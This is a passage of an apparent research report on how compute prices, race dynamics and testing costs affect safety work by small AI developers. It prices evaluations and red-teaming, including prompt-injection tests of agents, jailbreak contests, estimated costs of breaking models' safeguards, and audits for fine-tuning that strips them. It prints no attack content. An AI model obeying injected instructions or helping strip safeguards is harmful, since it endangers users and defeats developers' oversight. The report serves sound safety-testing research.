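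This model has no prices or budgets, but cheaper compute could matter in two ways. It could let more teams enter, which usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. It could also help followers catch up. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a follower that narrows the lead can make the leader less careful and the race more dangerous, even if the follower never wins.

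Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the price of compute into the model directly. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more capable. Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. The main result is that, for identical developers, cheaper compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is smaller than α/β.

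To see why, set α and β to 0.5 and let a developer double both kinds of compute. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16%, even though the developer uses twice as many GPU-hours for safety, because the more capable system is so much harder to make safe. This is a serious objection to counting GPU-hours of safety work at all. But although the paper identifies θ as the quantity to measure, it doesn't estimate it for real systems.

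Jensen and colleagues treat compute as the only input, so halving its price makes safety and performance cheaper in the same proportion, and the shift in relative prices shown in the table can't occur. Developers also can't enter or leave the market, so the model omits one of the likelier effects of cheap compute. They solved the model numerically at many parameter values rather than proving their results.

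Their findings on subsidies bear on compute grants, which are in effect a price cut for one developer. A large enough subsidy can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. A modest subsidy can do harm. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the less productive developer, as most compute grants to small teams would, narrows the gap and gives both sides a reason to cut corners. If it doesn't, helping the weaker developer is better than helping the leader. Even a subsidy to a more safety-conscious developer often lowers safety overall if that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rivals.

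*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines what happens when a risky technology becomes safer while two states race to deploy it. Each state can deploy a powerful version now, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger each time a state uses it, but a state may then use it when it would otherwise have held back, and the total risk can go up. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements do reduce the total risk. A small developer could raise the total risk in the same way if a cheap round of testing fixed half of a model's faults and the developer then released the model, which it would otherwise have kept to itself.

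In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But they find that a hostile laggard close enough behind to have a chance will cut corners for that chance.

There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Across 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind played unsafe more than those ahead. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, because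 in the fullest analyses the effect was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). These findings were also exploratory and came after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. One of those hypotheses was that a higher maximum risk would make people play safer, but the data showed no difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

### How well the models fit small developers

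Most small developers don't seem to be racing for a decisive prize. A team that fine-tunes somebody else's model, or trains one with 3 billion parameters, is not about to build the first transformative AI.

A small AI developer competes for customers, downloads or research funding, and if it loses one year, it can try again the next. Models of ordinary markets therefore fit such developers better than models of a one-time race.

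*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer. Each decides how much of its training data to label for performance and how much for safety, and aims for the best performance it can get without a safety failure bad enough to damage its reputation. The paper assumes that this safety limit is looser for the newcomer because the public and regulators watch it less closely. The newcomer can therefore outperform the established company with less data, though it needs more as the two limits get closer. Each company does only as much safety work as its limit requires, so savings from cheaper training would go into performance. If small companies compete this way, they won't spend part of their savings on safety unless somebody tightens the limit.

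Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more hopeful result for businesses that adapt a model they pay to use. These businesses bear the cost when the model gives bad advice or insults a customer, so they buy safety training until another example costs more than it saves. The amount they want is

k = (β × b × A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of each training example, *b* is how much inadequate safety training adds to costs, *A* is how strongly costs affect profit, and β is how quickly accidents become rarer with more examples. (*A* and β mean something different here from what they mean in the model by Jensen and colleagues.) If β is 1 and λ halves, a business wants 41% more safety training but spends 29% less on it.

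This result depends on λ being the price of safety training alone. Cheaper compute would also make capability runs cheaper, but the model doesn't include capability runs that the business could spend its savings on. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, and it applies less to teams that give their AI models away and pay nothing when a stranger misuses them. It predicts that the more safety training the original provider does, the less the business adds, which does seem relevant to fine-tuning teams.

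Small changes in assumptions can reverse conclusions like these. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also models a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its product, and finds that a weak safety rule imposed only on the specialists can backfire. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. The models are useful for finding mechanisms that might matter, but not for estimating how large the effects are.

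### Sudden changes in money and prices

A natural experiment would be better evidence, but no study seems to have measured developers' safety work before and after a compute grant or a sudden change in compute prices. Research on access to compute has looked at other outcomes. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors, and found that more compute was associated with more citations and more national funding. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) links the growth of compute since 2012 to a larger role for companies in AI research, while the role of universities ranked between 101 and 500 shrank. Neither result is much evidence of what a given team does with extra compute.

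The closest evidence comes from workplace safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied three events that changed how much cash some American firms had but not others: a tax holiday in 2004, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. In general, injury rates fell when firms had more cash and rose when they had less. This income effect was especially strong in firms with heavy debts. Safety spending is easy to cut when money is short because its benefits come slowly and are hard to prove.

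Higher prices for a firm's product can make its workers less safe. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) followed American metal mines as world metal prices changed. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. The mine had more money, but each hour spent training workers or running the machines more slowly cost it more in lost output. To separate the two effects, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose parent company also owned mines producing other metals. When the prices of those other metals rose, injuries at the first mine fell, because the parent had more cash to share while an hour of lost output at that mine cost no more than before.

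Cheaper compute both frees money and makes an engineer's time more valuable on capability runs, since the same engineer can run more of them. A cash grant frees money without changing what a run costs. If small developers behave like mines, a grant would do more for safety than a price cut worth the same amount. But they may behave differently. Digging faster directly causes injuries, while training another model doesn't make an existing one more dangerous. A mine also pays for much of the harm to its workers, whereas the harm from an open-weight model falls mostly on strangers.

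Researchers could get better evidence in two ways. If a compute-grant programme had more good applicants than places and chose among them by lottery, researchers could compare the safety work of applicants who received grants with that of applicants who did not. They could also study the rise in contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026. Teams whose one-year contracts ran out during those months had to pay more, while similar teams with time left on theirs did not. If the teams that had to renew cut their safety testing by more than the others did, that would be good evidence that compute prices affect safety testing. This second comparison would require data on each team's GPU-hours and staff time for safety work, as well as its number of releases.

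### Whether more testing changes a decision

More compute can produce better evidence. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of some type of request. A test with 100 independent requests has a 37% chance of missing the problem, while a test with 500 has less than a 1% chance. A team that could afford only the smaller test might release the model in the mistaken belief that it was safe.

But a team can also use its extra compute for uninformative tests. The easiest way to do more testing is to run more ready-made benchmarks, but Ren and colleagues showed that many of these mostly track general capability. They argue that safety researchers should focus on properties that don't improve with scale alone, and they warn that people often treat work as relevant to safety simply because a safety team did it.

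Even an informative test is wasted if the team would release the model whatever the result. To find out whether this is happening, developers would need to write down, before testing, which results would make them delay a release, retrain the model or restrict access to it. Anyone could then count how often the additional tests produced such a result and check whether the developer did what it had said.

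## What safety evaluations cost and which have become cheaper

How much a fall in GPU prices reduces the cost of safety testing depends on how much of that cost is compute. A team pays to run its model on the test, to have the answers graded, and for an engineer to set up the test and interpret the results. For a small chat model, running the model can be by far the smallest of these costs.

### The cost formula

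A test has N items, such as harmful requests. Each item uses T tokens, counting what the model reads and what it writes, and each token costs p. Multiplying the three gives the cost of one pass through the test. A team usually needs more than one pass. It repeats the test R times because a model can answer the same request differently each time, runs it on K checkpoints, and tries C configurations, such as different standing instructions or sets of tools. The full bill is

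cost = N × T × p × R × K × C + grading + staff time

The amount of grading also grows with the number of items, repeats, checkpoints and configurations, because each adds more answers. Most staff time goes into choosing the test, getting it to work and interpreting the results, so extra automated runs add little staff time unless people do the grading.

Companies that sell access to their models over the internet charge per token, usually several times more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. A team that runs its own model on a rented GPU pays by the hour, so

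p = price per GPU-hour ÷ tokens processed per hour

If a GPU rents for $2 an hour and processes 5,000 tokens a second, it processes 18 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.11 per million. Software that doubles the speed lowers that cost as much as halving the rental price.

### The bill for a small chat model

Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on collections of prompts including the well-known HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. HarmBench has 400 text requests for harmful help and StrongREJECT has 313. XSTest has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that look unsafe. Without the safe requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on XSTest. A team that runs all three must generate answers to 1,163 prompts.

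Suppose a team tests a chat model with 3 billion parameters, using prompts of 100 tokens and answers of 500. A second AI model grades each answer, reading 1,000 tokens, including its instructions, and writing 100. *SecProbe* (2026), a security test for coding agents, lists GPT-5.6-Luna, a cheap commercial model, at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. The team tests 20 checkpoints with and without a safety instruction and repeats each test five times, for a total of 200 passes. An engineer who costs $75 an hour spends two days on the work.

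| | One pass | 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $0.08 | $16 |
| Grading | $0.37 | $74 |
| Staff time | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Total | about $1,200 | $1,290 |

The 200 passes take fewer than 8 GPU-hours. If the model reasoned at length and wrote 5,000 tokens per answer, they would take 66 GPU-hours, or 3.3 per checkpoint, which is a third of the 10 assumed in the earlier estimate for SmolLM3. Those 66 GPU-hours would cost $132, about a tenth of what the engineer costs.

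The choice of grader affects the cost far more than the GPU price does. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an accounting of test costs by the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Grading all 200 passes with that model would cost about $5,200 instead of $74.

A cheap grader can miss severe failures. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of AI models of different sizes on the same conversations. A grader with 4 billion parameters rated 44% of the failures GPT-5 had judged severe as minor or as passes. Graders with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 4% of the time when it graded the conversations again. GPT-5 isn't infallible, but a grader that disagrees with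 it this often on severe failures is hard to trust. A team could grade most checkpoints with a mid-sized model and only the final one with an expensive model. At the Opus price, grading the final checkpoint's ten passes would cost about $260.

### The bill for an agent

An agent rereads its history at every step, so longer tasks cost disproportionately more. If each step adds *t* tokens, an agent that takes *k* steps reads

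t × k × (k + 1)/2

tokens in all. With 1,000 new tokens per step, 30 steps require 465,000 tokens of reading, but 15 steps require only 120,000, about a quarter as many. Many providers give a large discount on text the model has just read, which softens the increase. GPT-5.6-Luna's price for such text is a tenth of its normal price.

*AgentDyn* (2026) tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they work with. It combines 60 ordinary tasks with 28 attacks to make 560 cases. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a privacy test in which agents read 35,500 tokens and wrote 1,500 per task on average, provides a reasonable estimate of the tokens per case. One pass through 560 cases of that size would cost about $5 at GPT-5.6-Luna's prices and $361 at Claude Opus 4.1's. Running all the cases eight times on each of ten checkpoints would cost about $400 and $28,900, respectively.

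A small developer mostly tests its own model, so its bill is lower. A team with a 3-billion-parameter model would pay $184 for all 80 passes at $0.11 per million tokens. Protective measures can raise or lower the cost considerably. In *AgentPrivArena*, adding a second model to monitor the agent roughly doubled the tokens per task, while a simple privacy instruction cut them by about a third because the agent explored less.

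When a second AI model conducts the test, it can use more tokens than the model being tested. In Petri, an open tool, an "auditor" model invents a situation, talks to the target model and adapts to its replies. A "judge" model then scores the conversation. Gautam and colleagues ran Petri with small local models and counted an average of 717,000 tokens per run, of which the auditor used 467,000 and the target 111,000. With Claude Opus 4.1 as auditor and judge, and a 90% discount on text already read, a run of that size would cost $5.62, plus about one cent for the target on the team's own GPU. The cost could be higher because stronger auditors may use more tokens. In Gautam and colleagues' own tool, SimpleAudit, replacing the local auditor and judge with GPT-5 raised the token total by a factor of about 1.8.

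Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the guide to Petri, recommends using a strong auditor model and the strongest judge model available. Running the full set of more than 170 scenarios, with up to 30 turns each, takes a few hours and, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, "a non-trivial API spend". For a small developer that follows this advice, the cost depends mainly on what larger companies charge for their best models and hardly at all on what the developer pays for GPUs.

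People may also have to check the grading. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) tested seven agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking, where attackers tried to make them break safety rules. Two people each checked every verdict by the AI grader, and they corrected fewer than 5%. That is 1,500 checks per agent. At one minute per check and $75 an hour, the checks would take 25 hours and cost $1,875, about ten times the $184 of GPU time for the small model's 80 passes.

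### Costs that testers have reported

The best-known cost figures for agent tests come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which compares agents under standard conditions. It reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. It also estimates that one evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, including about $8,000 for the agent and $1,320 for an inexpensive grader. A stronger grader would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice as much as the agent.

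These are mostly capability tests. The leaderboard covers programming, web browsing, science and customer service, and PaperBench measures research skill. Safety tests of agents have so far been cheaper per run. *AgentDojo* (2024), a predecessor of *AgentDyn*, reports that running its 629 security cases on GPT-4o costs about $35. *SecProbe* budgets about $5,000 for 353 tasks on nine models, each in two agent frameworks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures whether coding agents succeed at harmful tasks, reports that the agent runs for 1,046 scored candidate cases cost $857.

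| Test | Type | Total | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Safety | $35 | $0.06 per run |
| SecProbe | Security | $5,000 | $0.79 per run |
| VeriHarm-Bench | Safety | $857 | $0.82 per candidate case |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Mostly capability | $40,000 | $1.84 per run |
| PaperBench | Capability | $9,500 | $475 per paper |

The comparison is rough, since the tests used different models in different years. The software around a model, called a scaffold, also affects the cost. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40% of tasks, while another, using GPT-5 in a different scaffold, cost $171 and completed 42%. The $40,000 spent on agent tests covered 81 combinations of model and benchmark, so a small developer might not need to spend that much. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), testing one agent on eight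 of the leaderboard's benchmarks cost a median of about $800.

For a team that only fine-tunes models, an automated safety check can cost far less than the training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that inspects a fine-tuned model and its training data for signs that someone has tried to remove the model's safeguards. An audit cost about $1 on average, compared with $120 for a fine-tuning job.

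The leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 runs on 54 models, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing because agent tests are expensive. Another common way to save money is to repeat each test fewer times, which is risky for safety. If an agent does something harmful in 5% of runs, a single run will probably miss it, while eight runs have about a one-in-three chance of catching it at least once.

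### How testers shorten a test

When Stanford researchers released HELM, a large collection of fixed-question tests, in 2022, running it on a single model cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees, or took up to 4,200 GPU-hours for an open model. Perlitz and colleagues later found that testers could use 100 to 200 times less computation and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Their method, Flash-HELM, first gives every model a rough test that uses little compute, then reserves the more compute-intensive testing for the models near the top.

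Another method, tinyBenchmarks, reduces the number of questions. It uses item response theory, which comes from the design of school exams. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a value *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model answers correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Once many models have answered every question, a tester can estimate *a* and *b* and predict the full score from a small set of the questions. tinyBenchmarks reduced a general-knowledge test this way from about 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

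Agent tests are harder to shorten because each item is a long task whose result varies from run to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents completed, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the agents' rankings. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead proposes stopping a run partway and predicting the outcome from what the agent has done so far. That might suit tests of ability, but it could miss safety failures, because an agent can behave well for 20 steps and then leak a password on the next one.

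### Rare harms need many trials

A test that ranks agents well can be bad at finding rare harms. Tasks that every agent completes, or every agent fails, don't help to rank agents, so a good method for shortening the test removes those tasks. Tasks that only a few agents fail help little, because their results vary little. If a fraction *f* of agents fail a task, the variance of the yes-or-no result is *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.25 when half the agents fail and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. But a safety tester may care most about a request that 99% of agents handle safely, because the exception could help somebody do serious harm.

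Random sampling has a similar weakness. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of requests, as in the earlier example, a test of 100 randomly chosen requests can easily miss the problem, even if it ranks the model correctly against others.

A simple rule gives the number of trials a team needs. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean result is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − *f*)^*n* to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives approximately

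f = 3/n

for large *n*. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials. The table applies the costs per trial worked out above, for the small chat model with the cheap grader and for agents at the average costs of AgentDojo and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound | Chat model | Agent, AgentDojo cost | Agent, leaderboard cost |
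|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $0.04 | $6 | $184 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1.16 | $167 | $5,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $12 | $1,700 | $55,000 |

Running 30,000 trials on a chat model is cheap, though somebody has to come up with 30,000 suitable requests. Running that many on an agent, at the leaderboard's average cost, would use up most small teams' budgets. Price was never much of an obstacle to testing chat models, but cheaper tokens could greatly improve what a small team knows about rare failures in agents.

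The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses 44% of them, the bound rises to about 5.4/n, so 100 apparently clean trials leave a possible failure rate of up to 5.4%. Running 100 requests 30 times each mostly measures how the model handles those 100 requests, so it does not count as 3,000 independent trials of how the model handles requests in general. The bound also does not cover an attacker who keeps changing a request until it works, which is the case that red-teaming addresses.

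Averaging repeated runs can hide a rare failure. Petri averages the repeats of each scenario by default, so on a measure where a higher score is worse, a model that scores 1 out of 10 in four runs and 9 in the fifth gets an average of 2.6. Petri can report the highest score instead, which is usually more useful for serious harms.

### Testing throughout development

Open Evals, a team at Hugging Face, says developers test during ablations, on intermediate checkpoints and on the final model. Its guide recommends tests that are cheap and fast enough to run repeatedly but still give clear results.

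Testing that often can become expensive even for small models. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series, 2,464 in all, so that researchers could study how models change during training. Perlitz and colleagues noted that testing checkpoints on this scale can cost more than pretraining did. Running the chat test described above once on all 2,464 checkpoints would cost about $1,100, at $0.45 per checkpoint including grading. The 560-case agent test would cost about $12,300, at $5 per checkpoint. An ordinary developer would test far fewer checkpoints, and testing whether a base model refuses requests makes little sense. But a team tracking safety through several stages of post-training can easily have dozens of checkpoints.

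In the twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints that Latif and colleagues tested, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the rate of unsafe responses in both the version that answers directly and the one that reasons first. The direction of change sometimes depended on the test, so a team that ran only one could miss a rise in unsafe responses. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, the reasoning version's unsafe rate fell from 8.9% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 13.8% to 15.3% on AILuminate.

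A team that shortens the test to save money may miss such changes, including the direct-answer version's rise from 4.8% to 9.8% on AILuminate. With 100 random requests per checkpoint, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be 3.7 percentage points, so the team couldn't be confident that anything had changed. With 1,000 requests, it would be 1.2 points, and for a chat model the longer test costs less than a dollar more per checkpoint.

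### Shared software and shared results

The two days of staff time in the chat bill are enough only if the engineer doesn't have to build the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free framework for running evaluations, includes more than 200 ready-made ones. It can retry failed runs, and the institute's *Running Evals* describes how to cap the tokens or money a test uses, which helps a team worried that an agent will run all night. Anthropic, which created Petri, points out that without a tool like it, a team studying how a model behaves in realistic situations often has to build the environments, read the transcripts and combine the results by hand.

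New test items have also become cheaper to write. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses tasks written by experts. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates, with low to medium confidence, that the experts' time was worth more than $500,000, and reports that AI-generated items for a similar range of jobs cost less than $1,000. GDPval isn't a safety test, but generated safety tests are similarly cheap. *VeriHarm-Bench* cost $1,224 to build, or $8.16 for each of the 150 cases kept in the final test. *SecProbe* puts the cost of generating a task at about $0.64. At that rate, all 353 tasks would cost about $226 to generate, compared with the $5,000 budgeted for running them.

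A team still has to work out which tests its model needs. Gautam and colleagues used the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing a model, and found that the main collection of Norwegian-language tests had no safety component. They also found that models' safety scores differed between English and Norwegian. On a 100-point scale, Qwen3.5 models scored 21 to 45 points higher in English, while Gemma 3 models scored 10 to 22 points higher in Norwegian. The scenarios differed between the languages too, so language may not explain the whole gap, but a team that relied on a ready-made English test could still pick the wrong model.

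Developers can also save money by reusing results that others have paid for. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common format for evaluation results and a public archive that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The paper estimates that rerunning the archived tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra expense of agents, repeated runs and human graders.

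A small developer with a new model gets only part of this benefit, because it still has to test that model itself. It can use archived results for other models, so a team that wants to compare its model with nine others could run one set of tests instead of ten. A fine-tuning team might also find scores for the model it started from. But five companies account for 23 of the 24 systems that appear most often in the archive, so a team that starts from a less popular model may find nothing.

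Old results are also useful for comparison only if the new test runs under the same conditions. Two groups reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model on the same general-knowledge test because they used different software. In Batzner and colleagues' archive, 98% of the results don't record which platform ran the model. A team that can't match the conditions has to test the comparison model again.

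Hugging Face's accounting suggests that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That seems optimistic, because using every result twice would halve the total cost, and keeping only the medium-difficulty tasks already cuts the cost of agent tests by at least half.

### What has become cheaper, and for whom

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that, among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. They attribute a factor of about 3 per year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

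GPU rental prices can't explain why a competent grader costs much less than it did two years ago. In Sarı's index, the median price for the group of chips that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026.

If grading follows the same trend, the $5,200 grading bill above would fall to between $520 and $1,040 within a year for a grader of the same quality. This is a guess, because Gundlach and colleagues did not measure how well models grade harmful answers. Testers also tend to move to better models instead of keeping the savings. In the same study, the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold per year, and the overall cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. A team that always uses the strongest judge available, as the guide to Petri recommends, may never see its bill fall.

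The table below compares what a team would save if GPU rental prices or commercial token prices halved. The cost of each test includes $1,200 of staff time. The audits are 200 Petri runs with Claude Opus 4.1 as auditor and judge. The agent tests are 80 passes through 560 cases, with software checking the results. The large model is hypothetical and costs its developer $2 per million tokens to run.

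| Test | GPU cost | Token fees | Saving if GPU prices halve | Saving if token fees halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat test, small model | $16 | $74 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Automated audits, small model | $2 | $1,120 | 0.1% | 24% |
| Agent test, small model | $184 | $0 | 7% | 0% |
| Agent test, large model | $3,315 | $0 | 37% | 0% |

Cheaper GPUs therefore most help mid-sized companies that run long agent tests on their own large models, especially if they need thousands of trials to look for rare failures. A team with a 3-billion-parameter model would gain more from lower token fees or from software that saves $300 of an engineer's time, or half a day.

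Some tests require training a model, so their cost depends much more directly on GPU prices. For example, testing a new model design's capabilities on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, requires training it 80 times for 12 hours each. That takes 960 H100-hours, or about $2,400 at $2.50 an hour. Hugging Face found no general way to shorten tests of this kind. The equivalent safety test checks whether further training can strip an open-weight model of its safeguards or teach it dangerous material, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do. A developer that wants to test its own safeguards this way has to pay for the training runs itself.

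## Red-teaming and who pays for it

A team can work out the cost of a fixed safety test beforehand by counting requests and tokens. It can't do that for red-teaming, because nobody knows how long the testers will need to find a failure. Red-teaming also relies more on skilled people, so cheaper GPUs may do less to lower its cost.

### From choosing harms to retesting

Suppose a small team has fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to answer health questions. The team's first step is to list the harms to look for, such as dangerous advice about medicines, and this uses no compute. General staff can write most of the list, but they may need a pharmacist, who is harder to find and costs more to hire, to identify which errors could injure someone.

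Staff then write instructions for the testers on what to look for, what counts as a failure, how long to spend and what they must not do. Writing them might take a day, and rewording them later costs almost nothing.

The next step is to search for failures. If people do this, the cost is their time, paid at a rate that depends on how much expertise they need to test for the harm. If AI models do it, as with Petri, the cost is mostly token fees for the attacking model.

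Judging the outputs is cheap when a failure is obvious, because an AI judge can sort thousands of answers for a few dollars and general staff can check a sample. But the pharmacist is needed again to judge whether an answer about doses would harm a patient. The cost of judging can therefore depend on scarce experts even when software did all the searching.

The team would probably fix what it finds by fine-tuning the model on examples of better answers. At the $8 to $24 per run estimated earlier, the training costs less than the staff time needed to write the examples. Compute would be the larger cost only if the fix meant pretraining the model again on different data.

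Retesting starts with the saved prompts that worked before, plus some harmless health questions to check that the model still answers them. This costs very little. But the model may have learned to refuse only the saved prompts, so the team also needs to search for new ones, which can cost as much as the original search.

### People and software

Automated red-teaming is much cheaper than human red-teaming. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 red-teaming exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and found time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier for an engineer, half an hour costs $37.50 and two full working weeks cost $6,000. The same $6,000 would pay for more than 1,000 Petri audits at $5.62 each.

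Some organisers pay testers in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports over $1 million in prizes for 19 public contests since September 2024. Contestants held 8.5 million conversations with AI models, so the prizes came to roughly 12 cents per conversation. That excludes the cost of building and running the contests, and a small developer would struggle to attract so many people by itself. Skill also seems to be unevenly spread. In one set of the tracker's figures, only 1,179 of 4,508 testers, about one in four, broke a model.

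*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one contest in autumn 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, about a third of SmolLM3's compute budget. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that testing agents takes much more technical expertise than testing chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. His company sells testing, so he has an interest in describing it as difficult, but he also said that an undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience.

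Even OpenAI limits its use of expert red-teaming and expensive outside studies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which reserves them for "Deep Dives" that supplement its automated tests.

The cost of finding a failure also depends on how well the developer has defended the model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the four leading models it tested could be broken for under $300 each, while the other two withstood the attacks. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, contestants often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes but needed many hours to break the best-defended models. A small developer with weak safeguards can therefore probably find its first failures for very little money,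 but finding more becomes more expensive as the team fixes them.

### Reading internal states instead of answers

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim in *N-GLARE* that their method cuts the cost of automated red-teaming at least a hundredfold by generating no text. The method reads a model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. This requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer has for its own model.

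The software gives the model four sets of conversations: ordinary ones, stored attack dialogues, plainly worded harmful requests, and the same attack dialogues with each reply replaced by a standard refusal. It records the model's internal state at the point where the next reply would begin. States from the ordinary conversations define a normal region. At each turn of a conversation, the software measures the angle between the direction the state is moving and the direction that leads straight out of this region. It then measures the separation between the distributions of these angles in different sets, which is zero if the distributions are the same.

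The final score is the average of two ratios:

score = ½ × (separation of attacks from ordinary conversations ÷ separation of plain harmful requests from ordinary conversations) + ½ × (lowest ÷ highest separation of attacks from refusals)

A high first ratio suggests that the model still detects a harmful purpose when an attacker disguises it. The second ratio falls if the model's states distinguish attacks from refusals at only some points in the conversation, which may mean that the model stops resisting.

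Lin and colleagues ranked over 40 models by this score and compared the result with a ranking from 21 red-teaming protocols and more than 7,000 test cases. The two rankings agreed closely, though somewhat less as the number of models grew. The ranking by score also depends on which attack dialogues are used. Rankings based on different collections had an average Kendall correlation of 0.54, so two collections typically put about 77% of model pairs in the same order.

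The claimed saving in tokens depends heavily on how they are counted. Lin and colleagues count each pass through a stored conversation as one token, however long the conversation is, but for ordinary red-teaming they count every token the attacker, target and judge generate. They report a similar saving in running time, which is more convincing, although it leaves out the work of producing the stored attacks. Staff costs also remain. The 200 Petri audits priced earlier cost about $1,120 in compute and fees and $1,200 in staff time, so cutting compute and fees by 99% would reduce the total by about 48%.

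N-GLARE cannot discover a new kind of attack, because somebody has to collect the attack dialogues first. It produces a score rather than a harmful answer, so the team can't judge how serious a failure is or write a correction for it. Lin and colleagues validated the score against existing red-teaming tests, so it may miss whatever those tests missed.

The method looks more useful for deciding which checkpoints to test properly. When Lin and colleagues trained models to be safer, one of their internal measures changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs. It was a much less reliable early sign of changes in the rate of unsafe answers, which it led in 45% of runs and lagged in 48%.

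### Whether more attempts give better evidence

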